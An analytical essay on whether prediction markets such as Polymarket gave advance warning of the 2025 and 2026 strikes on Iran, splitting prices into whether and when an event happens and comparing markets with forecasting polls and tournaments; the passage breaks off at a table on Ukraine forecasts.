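The contract on Israeli military action against Iran before July began Wednesday 11 June at 25 cents. That day the US State Department confirmed that it was preparing a partial evacuation of its embassy in Iraq, and in the evening Donald Trump said staff were moving because "it could be a dangerous place". By Thursday the price was 53 cents, as *Betting market sees over 50% chance of Israel military action against Iran* (2025) reported on Investing.com. Trump avoided calling an Israeli attack imminent that day but said it was "something that could very well happen", and the bombing started within hours.

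Polymarket also had a contract on an attack by that Friday. Its window ran from 11 to 13 June, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records. The Guardian's *On Polymarket, ‘privileged’ users made millions betting on war strikes* reports that one user staked tens of thousands of dollars on the contract in the last 24 hours, when the price was about 10 cents.

The two prices were roughly consistent. A 53% chance spread evenly over the rest of June is about 4% a day, or 6% for the day and a half left until Friday night. At 10 cents, traders saw only somewhat more danger in the next few hours than a steady risk would imply. They thought an attack that month was slightly more likely than not, but had little idea that it would come that night.

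Press accounts written afterwards were more flattering to the markets. We Are The Mighty's *Gamblers on Polymarket predicted the latest Israel-Iran conflict* says Polymarket gave a 99% chance of an Israeli strike by Friday the 13th and an 88% chance of one in June. The same article describes Israel's declaration of emergency and explosions in Tehran, so the 99% price dates from after the attack began. The two figures also can't be from the same moment, because a strike by that Friday would also be a strike in June and so can't be more likely than one.

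The same article put the chance of a US attack before July at 26%. Over the next week that price swung widely:

| Time | Price of a US strike before July |
|---|---|
| 13 June, after Israel's attack | 26 cents |
| 17 June, morning | 46 cents |
| Night to 18 June | 72 cents |
| 18 June, morning | 69 cents |
| Within the 24 hours before the strike | about 43 cents |

The price on the 17th had dropped back below 50 cents after Axios reported that Trump's team wanted to meet Iran's foreign minister, according to cryptonewz's *Polymarket Odds on U.S. Military Action Against Iran Slide* (2025). It jumped that night after harsher American language towards Iran, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Bookmakers predict a US strike on Iran by July* (2025). Orrery's *The market moved*, a card generated from Polymarket data when the contract stood at 100 cents, gives a rise of 57.2 points over the previous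 24 hours, so the price must have been about 43 cents a day earlier, before the strike.

The price fell before the strike. Part of the fall was the ordinary decay of a deadline contract, which loses value as the time left for the event runs out. With no change in the daily risk, a price of 72 cents with 13 days left would fall to about 62 cents with 10 days left. The rest of the fall came from traders lowering their estimate of the risk. The implied daily risk dropped from about 9% overnight into 18 June to about 5.5% just before the strike.

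Polymarket had also opened contracts on a strike by each of several days. The Saturday contract covered 19 to 21 June, and Struct counted 1,254 traders and $6 million in volume on it. Orrery's card shows that its price rose 92.5 points to 100 cents, so it cost 7.5 cents at some time in the last 24 hours. A steady risk of 5.5% a day would have made it worth 5 or 6 cents. *Profiting from War*, an independent investigation by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective with the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, reports a roughly similar figure: about ten hours before the attack, the odds on a strike before midnight were about one to ten.

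In the final hours before the strike, the prices of the Saturday, Sunday and Monday contracts jumped together. ACDC marked every hour in which a contract's price changed by more than two standard deviations. In the Thursday and Friday contracts, which expired without a strike, these large moves came at the start of trading, while traders were still working out a price. In the other three, they came on Saturday, a few hours before the strike began at about 18:40 Washington time.

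This makes it hard to accept the best-known figure from that week. Froman wrote that prediction markets gave a 58% chance of a US strike "by the end of the week", with the B-2 bombers already on their way, while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. Froman names no contract and no hour. The nearest match is the Sunday contract, whose window ran from 19 to 22 June according to Struct. It had to cost at least as much as the Saturday contract and no more than the one for the whole of June, so it stood between 7.5 and 43 cents if Orrery's figures for those two contracts date from about the same moment. Froman may have mislabelled a price from the June contract, which rose from 45 to 72 cents several days earlier, or may have used the Sunday contract's price during the jump on Saturday afternoon. In the first case traders had not predicted a strike that week, and in the second they predicted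 it a few hours ahead. The comparison with the experts still holds in a weaker form, since traders who gave a 43% chance for the rest of June were not dismissing a strike.

### Why surprise is to be expected

This is consistent with Gartzke's argument in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), which starts from the cost of fighting. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each between 40 and 60. If both know this, they settle.

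Two governments fail to settle a dispute when one misjudges the other's strength or willingness to fight and demands too much. Talking doesn't correct the misjudgment, because both sides gain by exaggerating. If an outsider has good evidence that war is coming, the governments can see it too and use it to reach a deal that avoids the war. The wars that still happen are the ones whose causes nobody could observe beforehand. In a statistical model, those causes fall in the error term, the part that the measured variables leave unexplained.

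The argument is strong for the weeks before anyone has made a decision, and it applies to traders as much as to analysts. At that stage a price can reflect how dangerous a crisis is, but there is no date to discover. The argument is much weaker once a government has decided to attack, because a small number of people then know the date and only secrecy keeps it out of the price.

The length of that second stage varies. Israel's government approved its attack on Iran of 26 October 2024 only days beforehand, according to Israeli security sources cited by Middle East Eye. A month earlier, the price of a contract on that attack could not have reflected the decision, whoever was trading it. Approved attacks can also be cancelled. In June 2019 Trump called off a strike on Iran ten minutes before it was due, by his own account. ACDC suggests that people with inside knowledge may wait until the last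 hours to place large bets because plans can change. If so, the best-informed trades will tend to come when they give the least warning.

Governments also try to mislead observers. The US operation in June 2025 used decoy bombers. The real bombers were long-range stealth aircraft that needed no visible build-up in the region, so observers watching for carriers and refuelling planes had little to see.

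Government bond markets, which are older and much larger, have had the same trouble. Investors who fear a war demand a higher return for lending to the governments involved, so bond prices reflect the danger they see. Thomas Chadefaux's *Market Anticipations of Conflict Onsets* (2017) found that bond investors generally priced in too little danger beforehand and were then surprised when the fighting started. The surprise alone wouldn't prove that they had underestimated the danger, since prices also move sharply when a war breaks out that investors had correctly given a 30% chance. Proof would also require examining crises that ended without war. But the finding does suggest that poor advance warning of strikes on Polymarket isn't just a problem of a young exchange full of gamblers.

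### Clues, leaks and people who know

Any of three things may cause a price to rise before an event is reported, and some are more useful to a reader than others.

Public clues are the most common source of early price moves in the June 2025 record. The doubling on 11 and 12 June followed an embassy evacuation and a president's remarks, both reported in the newspapers. A price that moves this way is a quick summary for somebody who hasn't time to read the news, but it adds little for an analyst who has already read it. It is also only as reliable as the clues. News of possible talks pushed the June contract below even odds four days before the bombing.

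Trades by people who know the plan would be far more useful as a warning. They should come shortly before the event, in contracts that are about to expire, without any news to explain them. The Saturday jump in June 2025 fits that description. So does the surge in bets on a strike on Iran in February 2026, which began an hour before the bombing, according to *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026). By contrast, the price of the contract on US forces entering Iran did not move in the last two hours before the entry on 3 April. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* treats it as a contract that traders mostly got wrong. Its average price that day was 26 cents, down from 46 cents on 25 March.

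A leak is a third case, in which secret information reaches people who were not meant to have it and they act on it. Trading alone can leak a secret, because every Polymarket trade is public and anyone can look for accounts with suspiciously good records and copy them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes this happening before the strikes of June 2025 and February 2026, when large traders and automated accounts bought heavily into positions after likely insiders had taken them. Copying turns one person's modest bet into a visible price move. This is how a secret could become a public warning, and David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the group, points out that foreign armies can read it too. But copiers don't know whether an account has inside information or has merely been lucky, and the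 price will jump in the same way if they follow a lucky one.

It is not yet clear whether prices usually move before strikes are discussed on open channels, such as Telegram accounts that track aircraft. *CausalAlpha* (2026) proposes to test this with a causal graph that includes Polymarket prices and an index built from such channels. It cites six trading accounts that made about $1.2 million on Iranian military developments before the strikes reached the news. However, the sequence it sets out to test runs from the channels to Polymarket and then to financial markets, which would mean that Polymarket prices move after the channels.

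The 208 events also can't show whether a price moved early because a trader knew about a strike in advance or because a trader read a post that the agent missed. The agent's dates and the prices often disagree by three hours, which is longer than an hour's lead like the one in February 2026.

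## Whether an event will happen and when it will happen

A price such as the 20 cents for a US strike on Iran by 28 February 2026 combines the chance that a strike will happen at all with the chance that it will happen by the deadline. A reader can't separate the two from one contract alone.

### Splitting a price in two

Fan and colleagues separate the two chances by reading all the contracts on a deadline ladder together. They write the price of the contract with deadline *d* as

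F(*d*) = π × G(*d*).

F(*d*) is the chance that the event happens by *d*, and π is the chance that it happens by the last deadline on the ladder. G(*d*) is the chance that it happens by *d* if it happens by the last deadline. The price of the last contract gives π, and dividing the price of the contract for *d* by π gives G(*d*). The method needs prices that never fall as the deadline moves later. Where they do fall, it averages the neighbouring prices that are out of order. Large corrections were rare, since a contract with a later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than one with an earlier deadline on only 0.6% of the days studied.

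For the Iran ladder on 21 February, π was 0.75. The last column below shows what the prices would have been if traders had agreed on the 75% but had no idea of the date, and the daily risk had therefore been constant until the end of December.

| Deadline | Price, F | G | Price at a constant daily risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 31 March | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 31 December | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

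Traders gave the strike a 75% chance of happening in the 313 days to the end of the year. If the risk had been the same every day, the chance of a strike in the 7 days to the first deadline, 28 February, would have been about 0.03, or 1 − 0.25^(7/313). Traders put that chance more than six times higher, so they did have information about the timing. They still thought that a strike, if it came by the end of the year, had only about a 27% chance of coming by 28 February.

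The same split works for profits. A trader who bought a Yes share for 20 cents that day made 80 cents a week later. About 7 cents came from the strike happening at all (G × (1 − π), or 0.27 × 0.25), and the other 73 cents came from it happening by 28 February (1 − G). Fan and colleagues applied this split to 9.3 million trades on conflict ladders and added up the absolute values of the gains and losses. Bets on the date accounted for $836 million and bets on whether the event would happen for $662 million.

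### Two months of prices on one strike

Traders initially timed the strike on Iran too early. *Trump's Venezuela Strike Raises Odds Of A Broader War With Iran* (Verma, 2026) reports that after the US raid on Venezuela on 3 January, the contract on a strike by 31 January rose from 10 to 18 cents within a day. The contract for the end of March stood at 28 cents and the one for 30 June at 35 cents.

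By 14 January, the contract on a US strike on Iran by 31 January had reached 78 cents. The Pentagon was weighing how to strike, possibly within hours or days, and Iran was closing its airspace to commercial flights, according to cryptonewz (2026). A new account staked $40,000 on a strike by the end of that day. No strike came in January, and the contract settled No.

Thin trading can't explain the mistake, since people traded $41.8 million on that contract, according to PolyCoach's *US strikes Iran by January 31, 2026?*. One of the contract's most profitable accounts bought Yes and made about $227,000. It typically held its shares for a day, so it must have sold them before the price went to zero.

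On 30 January the contract for 28 February cost about 60 cents. By 26 February it had fallen to 9.5 cents, according to Hammerhead Intelligence's *Iran Continues to Command Traders' Attention* (2026), although the US military had by then moved more than 150 aircraft to bases in Europe and the Middle East. On the day before the strike, the contract cost 7 cents.

Fan and colleagues present this history as prices misjudging the date in both directions. For January that is a fair description, although events priced at 78 cents should fail to happen about one time in five. The February prices look less like a misjudgment when compared with a contract whose daily risk never changes:

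| Date | Days left | Price of the 28 February contract | Fair price at a risk of 3% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 29 | about 60 cents | 59 cents |
| 21 February | 7 | 20 cents | 19 cents |
| 26 February | 3 | 9.5 cents | 9 cents |
| 27 February, a day before the strike | 2 | 7 cents | 6 cents |

The price may have swung between these dates, but on all four it was close to what a steady daily risk of 3% implies. Nearly all of the fall from 60 cents to 7 came from having fewer days left before the deadline. Traders had no sign that 28 February was more dangerous than the days around it.

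The clues traders had pointed to a later date. On 21 February the White House gave Tehran 15 days, until 8 March, to conclude a nuclear agreement, and the two governments had scheduled talks in Geneva for 26 February. IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) listed the prices on 23 February: 2% for a strike that day, 3% by the 24th, 6% by the 25th, 9% by the 26th and 13% by the 27th. The daily increases were 1, 3, 3 and 4 points, which is at most a slight lean towards the end of the week. The article suggested that traders saw the talks as a turning point because the odds rose through the week, but the odds of a strike by a given date always rise as that date gets later.

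A day before the strike, 19 contracts that would later settle Yes were still trading. The 16 that cost less than 50 cents all had deadlines within 16 days of the strike, and the 3 that cost more had deadlines at least a month after it. Traders therefore thought a strike was more likely than not by some date between the middle and the end of March. A steady risk of 3% a day gives nearly the same date, since the total chance of a strike reaches 50% after 23 days.

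The New York Times analysed trading in the last hours before the strike in *How Anonymous Bettors Cashed In on the Iran Strike*. *Prediction Markets Face Scrutiny Over Geopolitical Forecasting* (2026) reports that the odds of a strike by 28 February stayed between 7% and 26% for most of the 27th. A surge of large bets followed, which led the economist Eric Zitzewitz to suspect that somebody knew the timing. Quartz's *A Polymarket bet placed shortly before news of U.S. strikes on Iran* reports a price of 17 cents about 71 minutes before news of the attack broke. That was well below even odds, but the contract had only about a day left, so the implied daily risk had risen from about 4% to 17% in a day. A reader could have seen this change by following the daily risk rather than waiting for the price to pass 50 cents.

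### Scoring the two parts separately

One strike can't show how much prices usually reveal about dates. Fan and colleagues studied 282 ladders, including some whose event never happened. They read each ladder at midnight Greenwich time on every day when at least two of its deadlines had recent trades, which gave them 12,573 ladder-days (one ladder on one day).

They graded each forecast with the log score, the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A forecast that was certain and right scores 0 bits, one that gave the outcome 50% scores −1 bit, and one that gave it 25% scores −2 bits. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe.

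The log score can be split into a score for whether the event happens and a score for when, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A ladder's probability that the event falls between two neighbouring deadlines is π times the share of G between them, so the log score is log₂ π for whether plus the log₂ of that share for when. Suppose the Iran ladder on 21 February had consisted of only the three contracts above. The strike came by the first deadline, so the score is log₂ 0.20, or −2.32, which is the sum of log₂ 0.75 (−0.42) for whether and log₂ 0.27 (−1.91) for when. If the event doesn't happen by the last deadline, the score is log₂(1 − π) for whether, and there is no score for when.

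A score means little until it is compared with the score of a forecast that lacks the information being tested. For whether an event will happen, the comparison forecast is a base rate, meaning how often the event had happened on ladders about other conflicts whose last deadline was about as far away. For when it will happen, the comparison forecast is the market's own π spread over the days to the last deadline at a constant daily risk, as in the last column of the first table.

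On the three-contract version of the Iran ladder, the prices gave the correct week a 20% probability and the constant-risk forecast gave it 3%, so the prices did better by 2.7 bits on when the event would happen. On whether it would happen, they beat the base rate by about 1.2 bits if that rate was one third, the share of all ladder-days whose event happened. The ladder was therefore more informative that day about when the event would happen than about whether it would.

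Most days were different. Confident dates that turn out wrong lose what confident dates that turn out right gain. At 78 cents for a strike by 31 January, the traders of 14 January left at most 22% for every later date, and the constant-risk forecast would have put most of its probability there. These are the averages over all ladder-days:

| | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Information in prices, per ladder-day | 0.25 bits | 0.04 bits |
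| Reduction in the error of the comparison forecast | 28% | 9% |
| 95% interval for that reduction | 23% to 37% | −7% to 26% |

About 13% of the information in prices concerned the date. This share is low partly because a ladder can score on timing only if its event happens. But even on the 4,192 ladder-days whose event did happen, the timing gain was only 0.11 bits, which means that prices typically gave the right interval about 8% more probability than the constant-risk forecast did, for instance 21.6% instead of 20%.

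Prices contained little information about timing, and almost all of it came when traders already expected the event. On the 3,570 ladder-days with π of at least 0.5, prices provided 0.13 bits of information about the date, and those days supplied 96% of the timing information. On the 4,335 ladder-days with π below 0.2, prices predicted the date less accurately than assuming a constant daily risk would have. The ladder is therefore a poor guide to the date of a strike that most traders consider unlikely.

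Fan and colleagues also worked out a single date from each ladder of deadlines. For the 50 events with at least two deadlines trading the day before the event, they took the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more as the implied date. For 8 events, no deadline reached 50 cents. For the other 42, the implied date fell a median of 18 days after the event, and only 11 of the implied dates were within three days of it.

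The 18-day lag is about what well-calibrated traders would show if they knew how dangerous the crisis was but had no inside knowledge. Contracts whose deadlines have passed no longer trade, so the implied date is hardly ever too early and its errors don't cancel out. A trader who correctly believes that an event has a 4% chance of happening each day will estimate even odds of it happening within the next 17 days, and will repeat that estimate every day until it happens. The lag is evidence that the typical daily risk on the eve of these events was only a few per cent.

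### Doubts about the one-eighth figure

The timing result is very uncertain because the ladders come from only 45 storylines. Repeatedly resampling whole storylines, to see how much the result depended on a few of them, gave an interval from a 7% increase in error to a 26% reduction. The data therefore can't rule out that prices contain no information about dates. Scoring by squared error instead of the log score gave a similar range, from a 4% increase to a 21% reduction.

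The interval does exclude zero in one version of the test, where the comparison forecast let the hazard rate vary with time, using a Weibull distribution fitted to the other storylines. Prices reduced that forecast's error by 18%, with an interval of 8% to 26%. But that is because the fitted curve did worse than a constant daily risk, as the speed of past conflicts was a poor guide to the speed of the next one. *ForesightFlow* had proposed the same kind of curve as a natural improvement on a constant hazard.

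A hazard rate fitted to the wrong contracts can be badly misleading. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* estimated one from military and geopolitical contracts that had settled Yes. It found a half-life of 2.9 days, so half of the events came within about three days of the contract's opening. PolyCoach gives 3 January as the opening date of the 31 January contract on Iran, and the strike came 56 days later. With a half-life of 2.9 days, the chance of a wait that long is less than one in 500,000. The estimated half-life is so short because it leaves out contracts on events that never happened, and because Polymarket often opens a contract when an announcement or a summit is already close. Almost any price would seem to contain information about timing when compared with such a poor baseline.

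Prices may carry little timing information partly because Polymarket lists few deadlines per event. A ladder needs only two deadlines to qualify, and the average ladder has fewer than five contracts, compared with 63 on the Iran ladder. If the only deadlines are the ends of two months, prices can't show whether traders expect the event on the 3rd or the 28th of a month, however much the traders know.

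The comparison forecast is also hard to beat, because it starts from the market's own π. A high π on a short ladder already implies that the event is likely to happen soon. If traders are 95% sure of an event within 30 days, a constant daily risk puts half of the probability in the first week. If word of an approved strike leaked and pushed up every price on a short ladder, most of that rise would count as information about whether the strike will happen rather than when.

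The boundary between whether and when depends on the last deadline the exchange listed. Without the Iran contracts with deadlines after March, π on 21 February drops from 0.75 to 0.63 and G for 28 February rises from 0.27 to 0.32. This moves a quarter of a bit of the score from one part to the other, although no trader has changed their view. The figure of one eighth is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how informative prices are about the near future.

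Reading prices once a day leaves out the last hours before an event. The final reading before the strike on Iran was at midnight Greenwich time. Overton and Pan found that bets surged between 05:00 and 06:00 and that the first strikes came at 06:15, so the study's timing score leaves out the surge.

The method of dating events also affects the results slightly. Most of the analysis used dates inferred from prices alone. For the ladders of 70 events that also had dates from news reports, using those dates instead raised the reduction in squared timing error from 18% to 23%.

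### A seven-day warning from the whole ladder

Most readers need to know whether the event is likely in the next few days, not the date it will happen, and they can calculate this from a ladder of contracts on the same event with different deadlines. If a contract expires exactly seven days from now, its price is the market's estimate of the chance that the event happens within the week. Otherwise, the estimate lies between the prices of the contracts that expire just before and just after that day, and Fan and colleagues calculate it by assuming a constant daily risk between the two deadlines.

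A two-week warning on 21 February has a target date of 7 March, which falls between the first and second deadlines if only the three contracts are used again. The chance of no strike was 80% by 28 February and 37% by 31 March, so it shrank by about 2.5% a day over those 31 days. At that rate it was 67% after seven days, which makes the chance of a strike by 7 March 33%. The first of the three contracts to run past 7 March was priced at 63%. The site also had contracts with deadlines in between, so the actual error would have been smaller, but a single contract always overstates the chance of an event by an earlier target date because its price includes the chance that the event comes between that date and the deadline.

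Fan and colleagues compared the two methods on the same ladder-days. For 494 of them, the event happened within the following week. The single-contract method used the contract with the earliest deadline at least seven days away.

| | Single contract | Whole ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, counting 50% or more as a warning | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Precision, counting 50% or more as a warning | 24.1% | 44.5% |
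| Precision when the threshold is set to catch half of the cases | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| Brier score | 0.062 | 0.033 |

The single contract's recall is more than twice the ladder's, but a reader who needs to avoid surprises can lower the ladder's threshold. When that threshold was set to catch half of the cases, the whole ladder had higher recall and higher precision than the single contract had at 50 cents.

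Reading whole ladders instead of single contracts would have cut false alarms by about a quarter. To catch 247 of the 494 cases, a reader of single contracts would have had about 1,170 warnings, 920 of them wrong. A reader of whole ladders would have had about 930, with 685 wrong. Even with whole ladders, about three in four warnings were not followed by the event within a week.

Treating a single contract's price as the chance of an event that week gave a worse Brier score than always forecasting the average of 3.9%, which would have scored 0.038. The whole ladder of contracts scored about 13% better than that constant forecast. The comparison slightly understates the market's performance, since nobody knew the 3.9% in advance.

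π alone was a weaker warning than either the whole ladder or the single contract. Average precision, which averages the precision over all possible thresholds and would be about 0.04 for random guesses, was 0.30 for the whole ladder, 0.25 for the single contract and 0.17 for π. This is the most direct evidence that a high price on a distant deadline isn't a sign of an imminent event, and it doesn't depend on the one-eighth estimate. A machine-learning model trained on the ladders of other conflicts did no better than the simple calculation. For warnings three days ahead, the whole ladder again did best, with 0.28 against 0.22 for the single contract.

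The whole ladder has a modest advantage over the single contract, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. The interval for the difference in average precision runs from 0.01 to 0.11. The effective sample is also smaller than the 494 cases, because one ladder can contribute a case on each of the seven days before its event.

Polymarket could calculate and publish a seven-day figure using only the prices already on the page. Fan and colleagues recommend that it do so, and that it report recall alongside accuracy.

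### Alarms that come too soon

Of the 180 contracts, 35 reached 50 cents but expired before the event happened. All 35 had fallen back below 50 cents by the day before their deadlines. Traders therefore no longer expected the event to happen in time, but a reader might already have acted on the higher price.

The harm from an early alarm depends on how long the reader can stay prepared. If an embassy had sent families home on 14 January and kept them away, they would have been safe when the strikes came on 28 February. An airline that cancelled its flights on 14 January and resumed them in February, after the deadline passed without strikes, would have lost money on the cancellations and still been flying on 28 February.

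The 180 contracts come only from ladders whose event eventually happened, so they can't show how common false alarms are in general. The seven-day test also includes crises in which the price passed 50 cents but the event never happened, so its precision figures are the better guide to how often someone who acts on these prices will act on a false alarm.

### Countries at risk and the moment of collapse

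Political scientists were separating the question of whether an event will happen from the question of when before Polymarket existed. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) tried to forecast coups, revolts and other removals of leaders that break a country's own rules. The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force sponsored the work. Between March 2001 and March 2014 there were 45 such removals in about 26,000 country-months (one country in one month), so always predicting "no" would have been right 99.8% of the time.

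They used a split-population duration model. An ordinary duration model, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients survive, assumes that everyone will eventually suffer the event. A split-population model allows for a group that is practically immune, such as Germany, Canada or Japan. It estimates both the chance that a country is at risk and how long a country at risk will go before its leader falls. The chance of a removal by a given date is the chance that the country is at risk multiplied by the chance that a country at risk loses its leader by then. This is the same calculation as on a deadline ladder, except that π is now the chance that a country is at risk.

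The two parts use different evidence. Wealth and type of government change slowly and differ mostly between countries. They help explain why a coup in Egypt would surprise people less than one in Sweden, but not why a coup comes in July rather than March. For the timing, the paper uses monthly counts of protests, threats and clashes within governments, which software extracted from news reports. It combines seven of these two-part models, each built around a different theme, such as protest, finance or unrest in neighbouring countries. Each model's weight depends on how well it predicted events from January 2010 to April 2012.

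If the daily risk is constant, a week without an event doesn't change the risk for the next week. In a split population, where some countries are immune, every quiet year makes it a little more likely that a country is one of them. Quiet periods can also lower the prices in a deadline ladder, a set of contracts on the same event with different deadlines. On 21 February, traders gave the Iran strike a 20% chance by the 28th and a 75% chance by December. Had the week passed quietly with no other news, the December contract should have dropped to 55/80, or about 69 cents, which is the 55% chance of a strike after the 28th divided by the 80% chance of no strike by then.

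On 8 May 2014, Beger and colleagues delivered their forecasts for April to September of that year. Out of up to 168 countries, the five with the highest risk were Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand. The Thai army seized power on 22 May. The model had identified Thailand as high-risk for the six-month window, but it did not show that the coup was two weeks away. Its timing component was trained on only 45 removals, the same as the number of storylines on Polymarket.

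## Forecasting platforms and conflict-warning models

Forecasting platforms ask people for the probability of an event such as a war, combine their answers and score them when the question settles, without anyone staking money. Two of the best known are Metaculus, a website that has collected predictions since 2015, and Good Judgment, a company that grew out of a tournament sponsored by US intelligence. Their forecasts are especially useful for studying Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, because Polymarket had no contract on it. Alexander noted at the time in *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kalshi and PredictIt, an American site for political bets, had none either.

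### From many answers to one forecast

A platform first has to get people to report what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a scoring rule that fails to do this, in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Someone who believes that an invasion has a 70% chance would expect to score 0.58 by saying 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.70 by saying 100%, so they would do better by exaggerating. The Brier score avoids this problem by using squared error, where lower is better. The same person would expect an error of 0.21 at 70% and 0.30 at 100%, and no answer does better than 70%. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

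The platform then has to combine the answers. Metaculus publishes a community prediction, which is the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, describe a more elaborate recipe with three steps. They discard all but the most recent fifth of the answers, because older ones miss the latest news. They weight each remaining forecaster by past accuracy, from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, and raise that weight to the fourth power, so the worst forecaster counts for one ten-thousandth as much as the best. Finally they extremize the weighted average *p*, which means moving it away from 50%, with the formula

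*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

Extremizing makes sense when forecasters hold independent evidence. Suppose two analysts both start at even odds on an invasion. One sees satellite pictures of field hospitals, the other hears that diplomats are leaving, and each clue alone justifies 70%. Someone who had both clues, and knew they were independent, would multiply odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 and get 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two analysts' forecasts is still 70%, which the formula raises to 84%. This correction corresponds to a slope of 2 in Le's calibration curves, close to the 1.83 that Le found for Kalshi's political contracts a few days before settlement.

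The extremizing formula also turns a 20% forecast into 6%. This improves the forecast if many forecasters each have a little separate evidence that nothing will happen. But if most of them know nothing, and the forecast is 20% only because a few have noticed something, extremizing weakens the warning.

### The tournament and the secret market

Much of this approach came from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a competition sponsored from 2010 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five university groups forecast 500 questions, such as whether a leader would stay in power, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It taught volunteers to start from base rates,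 put them in teams and gave extra weight to forecasts from the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters.

The superforecasters were the top 2% of thousands of people, and some people will reach the top 2% by luck. But AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. The correlation would have been close to zero if luck alone had decided the ranking.

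Intelligence staff had their own prediction market on the agencies' classified network. From 2010, about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts there, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Participants traded in points, which avoided conflicts of interest.

The two projects gave rise to a popular story in which amateurs beat spies who could read secret intercepts. Penn Today puts the superforecasters' advantage over the intelligence community at about 30%. In a more careful account, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence market on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. That method pooled superforecasters with ordinary volunteers and combined their stated probabilities, while the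 intelligence staff traded in a market, so the gap could come from the people or from the method. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also note that fewer than a fifth of those questions had settled when *The Washington Post* reported the 30% figure in November 2013.

Samotin and colleagues write that the secret market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Because reports seldom contain numbers, five analysts read them and estimated the probability each one implied. Over 99 questions, the market was more accurate than those estimates, but only about as accurate as the forecasts the five analysts had made themselves before reading the reports. The market may therefore have done better because the reports were vaguely worded, not because the analysts had worse judgement.

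Few people read the market's forecasts. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it in total. No agency would take it over from IARPA, and its funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could survive, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. Difficulty using the platforms came up in only 8%.

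Secrecy is a further obstacle to forecasting sudden events. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that an in-house market needs analysts from different desks to trade on the same question, which conflicts with need-to-know rules. Another Lowy Institute article replies that traders can show confidence through the size of their bets without revealing their reasons. That may work for a question about next year's harvest in North Korea, but a government seems unlikely to let the planners of a raid bet on its date where thousands of colleagues could watch the price.

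### Prices against stated probabilities

The tournament also compared markets with polls by randomly assigning people to one or the other. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the paper that Penn Today describes, covers more than 2,400 forecasters and 261 events over two seasons. In its results, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers, but polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers had weighted answers by recency and past performance and recalibrated the result. The analysis left out the superforecasters, so the polls' advantage did not depend on them.

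The polls' biggest advantage came early in questions that stayed open for a long time. Someone worried about a strike this week cares about accuracy shortly before a question closes.

Dana and colleagues removed another difference by having the same people trade and state probabilities. Their 535 volunteers traded on 113 geopolitical questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal in the South China Sea by a given date, and had to state a probability before each order went through. The table compares the market price with forecasts built from those probabilities. Its Brier scores add the squared errors for Yes and No, so they are twice as large as they would be on the scale used for Polymarket and Kalshi above.

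| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent fifth of the answers only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Average of the market price and the extremized forecast | 0.210 |

Dropping old answers accounted for nearly half of the improvement from 0.283 to 0.210, and extremizing for only a tenth. The full recipe's lead over the market is small, equivalent to assigning the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%, and could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Averaging the recipe with the market price gave the same score as the recipe alone, but the average beat the price on 85% of the questions, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). People's stated beliefs therefore contained information that their own trades had not put into the price.

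An organisation that can afford both a poll and a market should probably average their forecasts, at least for questions that run for months. The result can't be applied to strikes, because the questions stayed open for 102 days on average and the researchers averaged the scores over all those days. The last day before an event therefore counted for about one hundredth of a typical question's score. The traders also had no money at stake on their accuracy, since they received a $250 gift card for taking part in at least 25 questions, whether or not they were right. Neither experiment can show whether a poll or a market like Polymarket would move first in the last days before a raid.

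### Ukraine, winter 2021 to 2022

In early December 2021 a US intelligence report said that Russia had plans to invade Ukraine with 175,000 troops. Metaculus users were already forecasting the chance of an invasion in 2022. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists five of their dated forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022) gives the two forecasts for 31 January and 2 February.

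| Date | Metaculus community forecast of an invasion in 2022 |
|---|---|
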